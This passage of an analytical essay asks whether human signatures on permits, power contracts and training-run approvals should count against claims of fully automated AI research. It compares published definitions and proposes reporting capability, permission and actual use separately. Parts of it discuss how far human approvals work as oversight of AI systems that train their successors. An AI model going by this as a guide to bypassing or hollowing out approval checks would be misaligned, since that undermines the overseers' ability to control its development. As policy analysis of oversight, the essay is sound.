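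Clark adds that if AI research has not been automated by the end of 2028, that will show a fundamental deficiency in current AI technology. This follows only if permits and contracts do not count as part of the research. If they did, an AI system could do all the other work and still miss the deadline because a state refused to connect its next data center, and that delay would not be evidence of a deficiency in the technology.

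*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, is more explicit about whose work AI must be able to do. It concerns systems that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. This excludes a finance chief, even one who works from home, so a claim of full automation could still be true if her signature were required. It also excludes the electricians who wire the data center.

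Forethought then asks how fast AI could improve with a fixed amount of hardware, so its scenario does not need another power contract. Forethought acknowledges that the amount of hardware would probably keep growing in practice, which would make rapid acceleration more likely.

The definition from Toner and colleagues is harder to apply. It covers improving hardware but not buying or renting it, so making a better chip can count as AI research, but ordering 100,000 of them does not.

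Toner and colleagues list managing hardware among the functions that support research, but in one of their scenarios, full automation fails partly because AI cannot operate data centers. A reader could therefore cite the report for either answer on whether work at the site counts. They define full automation as AI systems driving the entire research process, and a company could argue that an officer who signs what the systems propose is not driving the process.

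### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main measure of automated research requires people to be absent.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision".

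A signed power contract would not make either claim false. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, which are much larger roles than signing for electricity. OpenAI does not explain whether its automated researcher would also help obtain computing power, although it expects computing power may limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

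Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic's index of its own research estimates the share of the work that its model Claude leads under human supervision. Because the index counts supervised work, even a very high share would be compatible with people still signing permits and power contracts.

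The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three possible futures and that a shortage of energy or chips could stall progress in one of them. Anthropic considers that future unlikely. It treats energy as something that could slow AI down, so a data center waiting for power would not make its research any less automated.

### The case for leaving the steps out

A signature requirement depends on the law or another company, so it can change while the AI system stays the same. If a legislature let software certify air permits, a system that had failed a strict test could then pass it. The same system could pass in one state and fail in another. A stricter police form in Stockholm would have stopped the café's AI agent from applying for outdoor seating without making the agent less capable.

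A strict rule would also be almost impossible to satisfy. People signed for the land, chips and electricity of every data center now in use, so any model trained there would depend on human signatures even if no researcher worked on it. A forecaster could exclude past signatures and count only new ones, but would have to explain why a contract signed last year matters less than one signed this week.

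Leaving these steps out also gives earlier warning. Forethought thinks fully automated research could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months on existing hardware. A government that waited until AI could also obtain permits might recognize automated research only after most of that progress had happened.

### The case for counting them

The argument for counting these steps is that people usually care about automated research because they expect it to speed up AI progress. AI research can meet a definition of full automation that ignores hardware even while overall progress slows.

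Suppose a developer's progress depends on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Computing power grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for training, and efficiency triples (an invented figure), for a combined improvement of 15-fold. AI then takes over all the research and makes software progress twice as fast, so efficiency grows ninefold a year. If a halt to approvals stops computing power from growing, the combined improvement is only ninefold. Software progress would have to be about two and a half times its original speed to match the 15-fold gain.

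This developer could still pass Cotra's test, because its human researchers would have faced the same halt. The claim of full automation would be true, but anyone who used it to predict faster progress would be wrong. The example also assumes that research can continue at full speed without more chips, which is uncertain because estimates of the computing bottleneck conflict.

Another argument for counting these steps is that each one gives someone a chance to refuse. If a company announced that no human took part in its AI research, the public might not realize that an officer, a utility and a county board could each still block its expansion. But a signature is weak evidence of human control, since the officer might sign whatever the system sends her without checking it, as Jeffrey Stephan did with affidavits at GMAC.

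The arguments for leaving these steps out of a definition of automated research are better than those for including them. Anyone forecasting the speed of progress has good reason to state how much computing power the forecast assumes, but can do so without changing what "automated" means.

### Reporting capability, permission and use separately

Companies could avoid much of this dispute by reporting what their AI systems can do, are permitted to do and do in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover all three. Tests on research tasks measure capability. Permission lists record which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval they need. To show actual use, companies can track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is allocated and how much AI is involved in important decisions.

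OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows why the distinction matters. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, even though Astra had not become less capable. Researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by giving more computing power to other models.

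A yes-or-no answer can also obscure how much AI has sped up research. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and criticized it for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before full automation. A company could truthfully report that its research was not fully automated because a few people still had to approve things, even if AI had made that research several times faster.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed scale. It divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of the task and a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

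If this scale were extended to power contracts, a system that negotiated them perfectly could stay at level 4 for years because utilities insisted on an officer's signature. Another system could stay at the same level because it made mistakes that the officer had to correct. Anyone reporting the rating would therefore also have to explain why a human approved the contracts and whether the company, a supplier or the law required it.

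A simpler measure would be the number of people who are still necessary. In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI would need thousands of people or tens of millions to sustain itself. But a head count suits physical work better than approvals, because a seven-member county board can stop a project that employs 5,000 builders.

Separate reports have weaknesses too. Capability is hard to observe if nobody uses it. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. Companies may also be unwilling to publish their permission lists. And a forecasting question needs one clear condition for whether the event has happened, so forecasters would still have to choose which of the three to predict.

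### A successor on an old cluster

Suppose an AI system spends nine months designing and training its successor on a cluster the company already has. It chooses the ideas, runs the experiments and fixes the failures without a researcher's help. Meanwhile, another copy of the system negotiates a 500-megawatt electricity contract for the next cluster. The finance chief spends two days reviewing the contract, asks for a lower exit fee and signs it.

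The company can say that AI did all the research on the successor if signatures do not count. Otherwise, it can make that claim only about work on its existing chips, because the expansion needed a person to sign for it.

Reporting the three things separately would tell an outsider more:

- **Capability:** the system trained a successor from start to finish and negotiated a contract that both companies accepted.
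- **Permission:** the company let the system run experiments and training without approval, but the utility required an officer's signature.
- **Actual use:** researchers spent no time on the successor, while the finance chief spent two days on the contract and changed one term.

The result could be different if an officer also had to approve the training run itself.

| Claim | Officer signs only for the next cluster | Officer also has to approve the training run |
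|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 25 percent test | Signature does not affect it | Approval does not affect it, unless the officer is technical staff |
| Clark's "no-human-involved", taken literally | False if obtaining the next cluster is part of AI research | False |
| Clark's model that can train its successor | True | Still true, because the approval does not change what the model can do |
| Forethought's substitute for remote research workers | Signature does not affect it | Approval does not affect it, unless it takes a researcher's judgment |
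| OpenAI's researcher under human supervision | Compatible | Compatible |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Not reached if people still have to maintain the chips and power supply | Same |

One successor would not be enough to pass Cotra's test or meet Forethought's definition, because both cover the work of a whole research staff. The company would have to show that its AI systems could keep making progress across many projects.

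The officer's signature on the training run also gives her much more control than her signature on the power contract. She can prevent the successor from being created by refusing to approve the run, provided the company enforces her decision. If she refuses to sign the power contract, the successor still exists and can start designing the next model on the old chips.
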